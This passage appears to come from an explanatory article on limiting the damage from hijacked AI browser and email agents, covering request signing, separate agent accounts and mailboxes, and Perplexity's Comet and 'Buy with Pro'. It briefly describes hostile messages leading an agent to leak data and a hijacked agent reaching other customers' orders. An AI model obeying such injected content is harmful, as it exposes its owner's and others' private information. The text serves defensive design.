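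Signing is also awkward for an agent like Comet that runs on users' computers. If every copy contained Perplexity's private key, anyone who downloaded the browser could try to extract it. Perplexity would have to sign requests on its servers or give each copy its own short-lived key. Signing is easier for an operator of hosted browsers because the key can stay on its servers.

Incentives are a bigger obstacle than the cryptography. Educated Guesswork notes that giving agents an identity works less well when the site doesn't want them there. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon's terms would have shut it out of customers' accounts. Agent makers are more likely to sign if sites offer signed agents something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or permission to do a limited set of tasks.

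### The owner's login or a separate account

An agent can act through its owner's login, as Comet does, or have an account of its own, like the agents in AI Village. The choice affects both the blast radius and how easily others can tell what happened:

| | Owner's login | The agent's own account |
|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked agent can reach on the site | Whatever the owner can | Whatever that account holds |
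| Whom the site sees | The customer | The agent, if the account is labelled |
| How to shut the agent out | End the session, which may log the owner out too | Suspend that one account |
| What the owner loses | A clear record of who did what | Saved addresses, membership benefits and simple returns |

"Buy with Pro" kept the agent out of customers' own accounts by placing orders through Perplexity's accounts, which could complicate returns. Customers also shared those accounts, so anyone who hijacked the agent might have been able to see other customers' orders.

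A shop could offer a better option, such as a secondary login that lets an agent search and fill a basket but leaves payment to the account owner. The customer could still use their saved address and membership, and the shop would know which actions were the agent's. Like CELLMATE's maps of permitted actions, this needs the shop's cooperation, and a shop that earns money from advertising may be reluctant to provide it.

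Email is easier, because anyone can create a second address without asking permission. Someone who wants help with travel plans could give an agent its own mailbox and forward only booking confirmations to it. A hostile message could make the agent leak the hotel's name, but not a bank statement that was never in that mailbox.

Giving an agent a separate mailbox does not protect the people it writes to. The agent can email as many strangers from its own address as from its owner's, so the operator still has to limit whom it contacts and how many messages it sends per day.
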